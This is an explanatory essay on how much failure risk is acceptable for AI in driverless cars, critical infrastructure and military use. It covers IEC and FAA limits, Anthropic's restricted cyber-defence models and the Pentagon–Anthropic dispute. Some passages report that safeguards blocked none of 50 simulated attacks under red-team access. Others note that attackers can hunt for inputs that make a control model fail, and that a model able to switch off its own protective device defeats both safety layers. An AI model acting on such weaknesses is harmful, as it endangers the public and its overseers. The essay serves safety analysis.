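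### How much safer the public wants driverless cars to be

The British government held six workshops on the safety standard and found moderate support for using a careful and competent driver as the benchmark, with more support when participants understood that this meant a better-than-average driver. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a stricter one. Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, calls the bar that human drivers set "way too low".

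In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, from either human drivers or driverless cars. They then compared the risk levels at which people accepted the two equally. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. About half of the respondents wanted the risk to be a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

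A car that is four to five times as safe has 75% to 80% fewer crashes. Waymo falls slightly short of that in the IIHS study but reaches it in its own injury figures. Its cars are not close to a hundred times as safe on any measure. The respondents came from one country and were asked about hypothetical cars, so people who have used driverless taxis might answer differently.

Waiting for near-perfect cars would also lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and driverless cars with 68% fewer deaths could take over half of the driving now. They would save 34 lives a year. If the city waited five years for cars that were a hundred times safer, 170 more people would die in the meantime. The safer cars would then save about 50 lives a year, and would need another 11 years to make up the difference. Waiting makes sense only if early deployment would prevent later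 improvement, for example because a bad crash turned the public against the technology. A regulator could instead allow cars that meet today's standard and raise the standard as the cars improve.

### What a firm may decide alone

A firm can set its own limit on the invoice agent's payments as long as it can absorb the losses. Bankruptcy would also hurt its staff and creditors, but many business decisions carry that risk. Banks are an exception because one bank's failure can spread to others, so regulators require them to hold capital against their losses.

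Courts can set the limit on wrong advice from chatbots if customers notice the mistakes and make claims. Many customers won't, so consumer regulators should be able to make a firm correct the fault and repay everyone affected. Regulators don't need to approve every customer-service chatbot in advance, because money can usually repair this kind of harm.

A public authority should set the risk limit for driverless taxis before they carry passengers, because compensation cannot undo a death. In the United States, companies still make much of that decision themselves, although some states require permits. Waymo (2026) says it reviews its system against acceptance criteria before deployment, and it acknowledges that its crash statistics do not establish what is safe enough. Its record so far is good, but the next company may choose looser criteria. Under the British system, the company would still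 supply most of the evidence, but the government would decide whether it was sufficient.

The law can also make sure injured people are compensated. In Britain, drivers must have insurance, and under a 2018 Act the insurer must normally pay people hurt by an insured car that was driving itself. Lawmakers could require similar cover for office agents whose mistakes could seriously harm outsiders, so that victims would not go unpaid because a policy excluded harm caused by AI.

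Individual firms are badly placed to judge the danger of a failure they all share. A thousand firms might each correctly decide that they can survive a day without their payment agent. But if they all use the same model and it fails, their suppliers may go unpaid on the same day, including some that could cope with one late payment but not with dozens.

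## AI in critical infrastructure

A failure in the software that controls a power grid can disable water pumps, telephones and hospitals, whereas a failed payment agent delays payments to suppliers. Most of the people affected by a grid failure also cannot choose another grid. Regulators and standards bodies have therefore set maximum failure rates for much of the equipment in critical infrastructure. An operator who wants to put a language model in charge of such equipment often has a threshold to meet already, but proving that the model meets it is difficult.

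### The limits already in use

A failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Koessler and colleagues cite FAA guidance from 1988 for this limit. The figure comes from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures of this kind and divided the allowed rate equally among them.

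An aircraft manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail, calculates their probabilities from the records of individual parts, and submits the analysis to the FAA. The design must ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is. The FAA sets no failure rate for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. For the most critical programs, it expects the developer to trace the code to written requirements and to test every condition that affects a decision. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that don't correspond to written requirements.

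The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body in Geneva, covers electronic safety systems in chemical plants, refineries and many other industries. Its standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). An emergency shut-off, which acts only occasionally, has a limit on how often it fails when needed, while a system in continuous use has a limit per hour:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of continuous use |
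|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the operator can tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which requires safety integrity level (SIL) 2. The operator calculates the hardware's failure rate, follows the methods in the IEC standard for writing software, and has someone independent assess the work. The standard is not law, but Britain's HSE treats it as good practice. Its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, although the committee had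 much older techniques in mind.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), like its British counterpart, starts from the risk to people near a plant. Under its 1986 safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, or to their risk of dying of cancer. That comes to about 1 in 2 million a year for accidents, for people within a mile of the plant, and 1 in 500,000 for cancer, for people within ten miles. In practice, NRC staff often use an easier test, which is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. With about 95 American reactors, that would allow roughly one such accident a century.

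These goals are not licence conditions. Operators must follow detailed engineering rules, and they use probabilistic models of their plants to estimate risk and compare it with the goals. When an operator wants to change a plant, NRC guidance treats an increase in core-damage risk of less than 1 in a million a year as very small. The NRC also expects operators to track the cumulative effect of such changes, which guards against small increases adding up to a large one, a problem that marginal-risk tests create for AI.

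### What a clean record can prove

Testing alone can rarely show that a system meets the strictest of these limits. If a system has a chance *p* of failing in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20), so *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This is the rule of three applied earlier to acne prescriptions and driverless cars.

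Showing that a shut-off fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 82 years at one trial a day. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in 1993 that statistical testing could not feasibly establish such low rates for software.

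Aircraft designers avoid this problem in hardware by combining parts. If each of two independent flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one computer to the 100,000-hour standard takes 300,000 hours, which is practical. But the result depends heavily on independence. If just 1% of failures affect both computers at once, the pair fails about once every 10 million hours, a hundred times too often. Language models built from similar data may well fail together, like the AI safeguards discussed under ALARP.

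### Why language models fit the calculation badly

The 3/*n* rule holds only if every trial tests the same system, matches the conditions of use, and adds new information. Tests of a language model can fail to meet each of these requirements.

Suppose a water company tests a model on 100 decisions a day. At that rate, 30,000 trials take 300 days. If the developer replaces the model after six months, the company has about 18,000 failure-free trials of a system it no longer uses. The new version may be better on average and still fail where the old one did not. The company should probably run a frozen copy on its own computers, but it would then have to do without later improvements or restart the count after each one.

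Freezing the model does nothing about unfamiliar inputs. If a grid operator's 30,000 trials all came from ordinary days, they would reveal little about how the model would act in a heatwave when two transmission lines fail and a sensor gives false readings, which is when a wrong decision could do the most harm. Conventional software can also fail in untested conditions, but engineers can read its code to see how it handles a reading outside the normal range, whereas they can't yet reliably work out a language model's response by inspecting the model.

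Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of distinct tests. If a tester writes 300 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, a model that handles one version correctly will probably handle most of the others. The evidence may be worth closer to 300 trials than 30,000, which supports a failure-rate limit of only about 1 in 100.

Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. Someone who wants to cut off a city's water will look for an instruction that makes the model fail and use it when failure would do the most harm. Random testing can't estimate how long finding one would take.

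### Limiting what a model can do

Operators who can't prove that a model is reliable enough can design the plant so that safety doesn't depend on it. Suppose a model controls the chlorine dose at a waterworks and selects a dangerous dose once every ten years. A separate device with fixed limits blocks such doses but fails one time in 1,000, so a dangerous dose reaches customers about once in 10,000 years. The operator needs strong evidence only about the device, which is simple enough for engineers to analyse and test with ordinary methods.

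The IEC similarly limits what process plant operators may assume about ordinary control software. Unless the software has been built to safety standards, an operator may not assume a dangerous failure rate lower than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Assuming that rate seems generous for a language model, since demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take one plant 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure.

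The model's own reliability still matters. If it commands a dangerous dose once a month, one will get past the shut-off about every 83 years. *ALARP Framework* (2019), by an industry group called the 61508 Association, questions whether the habit of designing a plant with too little safety and then working out which protective functions to add would itself satisfy the ALARP duty. The same question applies to an operator who installs an unreliable model and relies on the shut-off to catch its mistakes.

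The model must also have no control over the protective device. If the model can change the device's limits or switch it off for maintenance, one mistake can defeat both layers.

This design works best where stopping is safe. Many chemical plants can shut down until someone finds the fault, but a blackout is a disaster for some of a grid's customers, and an airliner can't stop in mid-air. In those cases the backup has to keep the system running, so the operator needs a simpler control program or a trained crew that can take over at short notice.

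Operators can also limit the model to giving advice. Staff at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, use generative AI to search technical documents, not to run the reactor. Advice can still cause harm if people stop checking it, and someone who has accepted 500 good recommendations is likely to accept the next one without checking it. Operators can reduce this risk by showing staff the readings behind each recommendation and having them regularly run the plant without the model.

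An AI model may be most useful before a plant starts up. If it writes conventional control software, engineers can trace the finished code to its requirements, test it and freeze it under existing standards. They then have to show that the code is reliable, but not the model that wrote it.

### Official guidance on AI in physical plant

The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, including the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Germany and Australia. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance lists risks including that safety processes may be bypassed and that a model of an industrial process may drift over time, for example if a pump wears out and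 the model's predictions no longer match the pump's actual flow.

Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guidance as four principles. Operators should understand the risks particular to AI, consider each use carefully, set up governance with continuous testing, and build in safety practices such as human oversight and incident plans. None includes a maximum failure rate. That matters less here than in NIST's guidance for firms, because an operator can take the limit from IEC 61508 or its own sector's rules, but the operator still has to find a way to show that the AI meets it.

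Nuclear regulators have neither banned AI nor set separate numerical limits for it. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan sorted possible uses by how much the machine decides, from giving staff information to acting without human involvement. In 2024 the NRC and the British and Canadian regulators published joint advice that scrutiny should depend on the AI's autonomy and the consequences if it failed. On that basis, a document search needs only light checks, while a model that controlled a reactor's cooling would need the heaviest. A current language model probably could not pass those.

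The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The postponed duties for these uses start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts start in August 2028. The duties require appropriate accuracy and human oversight but set no maximum failure rate. Until the duties apply, operators must rely on existing safety and cybersecurity law.

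### Restricted models for defenders

An operator may need a language model to defend its plant against cyberattacks, even if it would never let one run the plant. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker break in or help a defender fix the flaws first. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They expected hospitals and water plants to be among the targets. Some signatories have a commercial interest because they sell the models that defenders would use, but they also know better than most what the models can do.

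Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April, giving about 50 partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. It withheld the model from general release because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse.

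In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most cybersecurity work, while approved users meet fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the levels:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals |
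| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

Anthropic prohibits extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data at every access level. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that when Anthropic tested its safeguards on simulated multi-stage attacks, they stopped the public model every time and blocked 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50 attacks, as many as with no safeguards.

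Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators and that running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for the top level. This seems right, since a water company often needs to check a suspected flaw but rarely needs to build a working attack. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

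### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic publishes a count for open-source software, the freely shared code on which most other software depends. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
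| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of the rest may not need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counts only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The higher figure is probably the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the comparison. Neither figure includes fixes by partners such as Microsoft and Cisco to their own products. Todd reports that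 partners who answered a survey had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, but fewer than half of these partners said how many they had patched.

Human review of candidate vulnerabilities is the bottleneck. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand. It now offers unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the checking to volunteers. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

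Infrastructure operators may also have to stop a plant to install a patch. Anthropic's newer Critical Infrastructure Defense Program supplies models and engineers to security companies that protect utilities. Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it is unclear how these companies will test and install fixes without disrupting service. Publishing a patch can raise the risk for operators who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. A utility that can stop a turbine only once a year might stay exposed for months.

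Anthropic acknowledged these limits when it launched the programme, writing that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

VulnCheck found that attackers had so far exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it attributes to Anthropic. Defenders may have acted in time, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. Todd reports that attackers exploit AI-discovered flaws at about the same rate as all flaws, which makes the second explanation more likely.

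### How many defenders should have access

Giving defenders a model that is too dangerous for the public does not require a looser limit on harm to outsiders. A vetted hospital network is less likely than an anonymous customer to misuse the model, so giving the network access poses less risk.

This argument weakens as the number of users grows. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of letting a criminal use its access. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one case is about 18% a year. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced tools. With 100,000, there would be about 100 cases a year. To keep the chance at 18%, each organisation's risk would have to fall to about 1 in 500,000, which no vetting process could plausibly guarantee. Anthropic can limit the damage by monitoring use and cutting off accounts. Even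 so, access has to be weaker when more organisations have it, as it is under the three levels.

The best argument for early access is that attackers will soon have similar models. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have them within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. That period began in December 2026 and ends in June 2027. If the forecast is right, keeping the model from defenders would only waste the time they have left before attackers get similar ones.

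On balance, defenders should have access, starting with those whose failure would hurt the most people and who can install fixes. An operator with a two-year backlog of patches would gain more from extra engineers than from a longer list of flaws. However, the developer should not be the only one deciding which defenders get access. The US government helps review the top level, but operators in other countries have no say in who gets help. Published criteria would at least let an excluded operator challenge the decision.

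### The withheld cryptography findings

Defenders sometimes need a warning about a weakness and a replacement for the vulnerable technology more than they need access to the model. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

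Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers at little risk. The December findings, however, concern cryptography now in use, and replacing it takes far longer than patching one program.

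The companies defend this kind of testing by arguing that adversaries will make similar discoveries even if legitimate researchers slow down. That is a reasonable argument for looking for weaknesses, but not for selling the ability to find them. Both companies seem to accept this distinction, since they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

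Both companies plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, after expecting the move to take several years. Infrastructure operators may be unable to keep up. If an electricity company has 20,000 devices in its substations and its crews can replace 20 each working day, replacing them all would take about four years. The statement doesn't name any algorithms, so the company can't use it to decide which devices to replace first. The government could give operators a confidential order of priority, but the secret would be more likely to leak with each operator it told.

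## Military and intelligence users

The Pentagon has clearer written rules than most civilian regulators on who may accept a risk. Its safety standard for weapons and equipment, MIL-STD-882E, grades each hazard by severity and probability, and the grade determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. A sufficiently senior official may accept even a risk with the highest grade.

### Who signs for a risk

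The standard has four severity categories. A catastrophic accident causes death or permanent total disability. A critical one causes permanent partial disability or puts at least three people in hospital, a marginal one costs someone at least a day's work, and a negligible one does less than that. The table combines these with the standard's example probabilities, which apply to one item, such as a single truck, over its whole life:

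| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

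The Pentagon's acquisition rules determine who can accept each level of risk, as AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, explains. The service's acquisition executive, its most senior purchasing official, must sign for a High risk. A program executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes, can accept a Serious risk, and the manager of a single programme can accept a Medium or Low one. A representative of the troops who will use the equipment must agree to any High or Serious risk. Since 2007 the official accepting the risk has had to sign before anyone faces the hazard, according to a presentation from NDIA, the American defence industry's association.

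Suppose each of 2,000 self-driving supply trucks has a 1 in 500 chance of killing someone during its life. The risk is rated High. If better brakes cut the chance to 1 in 2,000, the rating drops to Serious and a less senior official can accept the risk, although the fleet will still kill one person on average. A chance of 1 in 900,000 per truck would also be rated Serious, even though the whole fleet would then have only about a 1 in 450 chance of killing anyone.

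According to another NDIA presentation, the Remote band is this wide because the committee that chose the numbers had too few levels to go down in steps of ten, so it skipped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The lower figure came from munitions work, where it "seemed unapproachable".

The severity scale also has no category above a single death. An accident that kills one soldier and an accident that kills 5,000 civilians both count as catastrophic, so a programme manager could in principle accept either if its probability was below 1 in a million. HSE's separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people avoids this problem.

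The standard treats software differently because engineers cannot base its probability of failure on historical data. It grades software by how much control it has and how much harm it could do. If a program can cause a death without human intervention, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code. If they don't complete that work, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. Since nobody can yet analyse a language model this way, a programme that put one in sole control of a lethal hazard would presumably need the acquisition executive's signature.

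Britain's Ministry of Defence instead applies ALARP and its test of gross disproportion. The American standard calls for the lowest acceptable risk within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance, which makes it easier to reject a precaution because of expense or delay. The ministry also makes named senior officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for risks to life. It adopted this system after an RAF Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

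Both systems deal with accidents, not the harm a weapon does when it works as intended. The law of war covers intended attacks and forbids those expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. An AI weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank raises questions of both accident risk and the law of war, because the attack is deliberate but the target is a mistake.

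### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* governs autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Senior Pentagon officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of the directive in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the latest public version dates from January 2023.

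CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears nowhere in it. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate.

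The directive's safety requirement is equally open-ended. A weapon must show "appropriate performance, capability, reliability" under realistic conditions, according to the Department of Defense's summary. A drone that picks the wrong target once in 100 attacks and one that does so once in 10,000 could both pass, depending on what the reviewers considered appropriate.

Cyber weapons are exempt from the review, and so are certain systems that defend bases and ships from incoming attacks while an operator supervises. Yet such defences have killed people on their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense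 Directive 3000.09*, a provision for a defence bill, would require the defence secretary to report these waivers.

### The White House rules and the civilian exemptions

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, ordering the Pentagon to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be in force.

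NSPM-11 is the main White House rule on AI in national security. It replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had prohibited some uses outright, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The new memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", but does not specify how often a system may fail. Further rules on governance and testing were due within 90 to 120 days, and part of the policy is in a classified annex.

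The administration argues that earlier rules imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rivals built autonomous weapons with little oversight. The civil liberties group EPIC replies in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Civilian AI law does little to fill these gaps. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army can use a program to search drone footage for tanks without complying with the Act, but if the police later use it to search for a suspect, they and the supplier must comply. In the United States, the White House budget office's rules on high-impact AI in federal agencies also exclude national security systems. NSPM-11 calls for consistency with those rules only "to the extent appropriate".

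### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Military AI faces few legal limits, so a supplier's terms of use can become the main constraint. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon began requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its contract's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human.

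In February Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. The government used two legal powers to make the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case in August, when a federal judge in California found no meaningful threat to national security in its products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing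 tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The second ruling let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude despite the first. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The cases concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither decision settles how reliable a model must be before it may control a weapon.

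The government had a legitimate worry that a supplier could switch off a model that commanders depend on in battle, and NSPM-11 now requires agencies to make sure that no company can do so. But ending the contract would have dealt with much of that worry. The Pentagon could answer that it would still have depended on Anthropic indirectly, because contractors had built Claude into their own systems. That argument supports an orderly replacement more than punishing the company for its views, which is what the California judge found the government had done.

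OpenAI accepted a weaker restriction in its own Pentagon agreement, announced at the height of the dispute. The agreement bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can largely decide how much this restriction forbids, because its policy requires only "appropriate" human judgement and Trump ordered a rewrite of that policy three months later.

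### Vendor, commander or legislature

A vendor knows its model's weaknesses better than anyone, so its warnings about reliability deserve weight. But it is unelected, it may not know how a classified operation uses its product, and its limits stop applying once the customer switches to a more compliant vendor. NSPM-11 makes that switch more likely because it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

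Commanders understand the battlefield and answer for what happens there. They can judge whether a drone's target is worth the danger to people nearby, but not how often the drone's software confuses a bus with a tank, because measuring that takes thousands of tests. They also have a mission to complete, so they will be tempted to accept an optimistic estimate of the error rate. MIL-STD-882E sensibly requires users to agree to a serious risk but doesn't let them accept it alone.

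A legislature has the best claim to decide which uses a country will permit, and its committees can examine secrets that voters cannot, but it acts slowly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. A Senate committee approved AI rules in June, but in October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust rules in the bill.

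Congress should set the limits on lethal force and domestic surveillance, and require the Pentagon to turn them into failure rates that independent testers can check. Commanders would decide individual cases within those limits. Vendors should disclose their test results and remain free to refuse a sale, but should not be able to disable a system that troops already rely on. A vendor's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, but it may be the only outside limit until Congress acts.

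### Whether national security justifies a higher threshold

The usual argument for accepting more risk in defence is that doing nothing can be deadlier. In a hypothetical example, drone attacks would kill ten soldiers a year at a base. An automatic gun would reduce that to two, but its mistakes would kill another 0.5 soldiers a year on average. Banning any weapon likely to kill soldiers on its own side would therefore result in 7.5 more deaths a year.

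This is a good argument for counting the lives a system saves, but civilian regulators can do that too. The argument also depends on comparing the gun with the best alternative. Suppose a version that waits for an operator's approval is slightly slower, so that attacks kill 2.3 soldiers a year, but its mistakes kill only 0.1. The total would be 2.4, compared with 2.5 for the fully automatic gun, so the slower version would be safer. If the mistakes killed villagers instead of soldiers, the total alone could not justify their deaths, because they would die to protect somebody else.

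Military users have more training than most chatbot users, which helps if they have time to check the machine's output. In 1988 the trained crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after misreading information that their systems displayed correctly. Large numbers of targets make checking harder. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that they had spent about 20 seconds approving each target from an AI system they knew was wrong about 10% of the time. Israel's army denied that it used AI to identify militants. If the account is accurate, the officers' approval did little to make the system safer.

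The third argument is that a chain of command makes someone answerable for each decision. This is an advantage over a company whose policy names no acceptable level of harm. But a chain of command only identifies who made a decision, and does not guarantee consequences for a bad one. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, admitted the mistake only after journalists had investigated, and disciplined nobody.

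Secrecy makes such failures harder to discover. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. The Pentagon has good reason to hide a weapon's blind spots, since an enemy would exploit them. But it could still publish the maximum rate of wrongful attacks it allows, which would reveal little about how to fool the weapon. It could also let cleared testers outside the programme check the weapon's test results. The Pentagon has an office for independent testing, but Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025.

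Foreign civilians cannot vote for the officials who accept risks on their behalf, but the law of war still protects them. A host country can also refuse American weapons, which gives the Pentagon a selfish reason for caution. In June, Senator Gallego, a Democrat, warned Hegseth that a rushed rewrite of the directive could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). His questions included how the Pentagon protects civilians in host countries and whether adversaries might provoke accidents so that the United States loses its bases (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). People in countries where American forces fight lack a host country's leverage, so they depend on limits the Pentagon sets for itself.

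Errors can also escalate a conflict. A warning system that examines 10,000 radar tracks a day and mistakes one in a million for an attack will raise a false alarm about every 100 days. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report was false. If the system had been able to fire by itself, its error could have started a nuclear war. Defenders of automation argue that missiles leave little time for a person to decide. That may justify automatic fire at an incoming missile, but not an automatic attack on the country that seems to have launched it.

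The case for a looser limit is weakest for domestic surveillance. Suppose an agency screens 250 million adults for 500 people planning violence. If its model finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, it flags about 250,000 innocent people and 450 real planners. NSPM-11 prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but American agencies can lawfully buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Even if the agency only investigates the people flagged and does not arrest them on the model's output alone, most of them would be innocent, and they could not object to an investigation they never learned about.

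Risk thresholds for military AI should depend on the use, rather than national security justifying one higher threshold for everything the military does. A ship's crew can reasonably accept a higher failure rate from a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at them, because they bear much of the risk and would probably die without the gun. A weapon that chooses which people to attack should face a stricter limit, and surveillance of citizens should meet at least the standard that applies to civilian agencies.

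### The UN decision of November 2026

International law could set limits that no single government can rewrite. The countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

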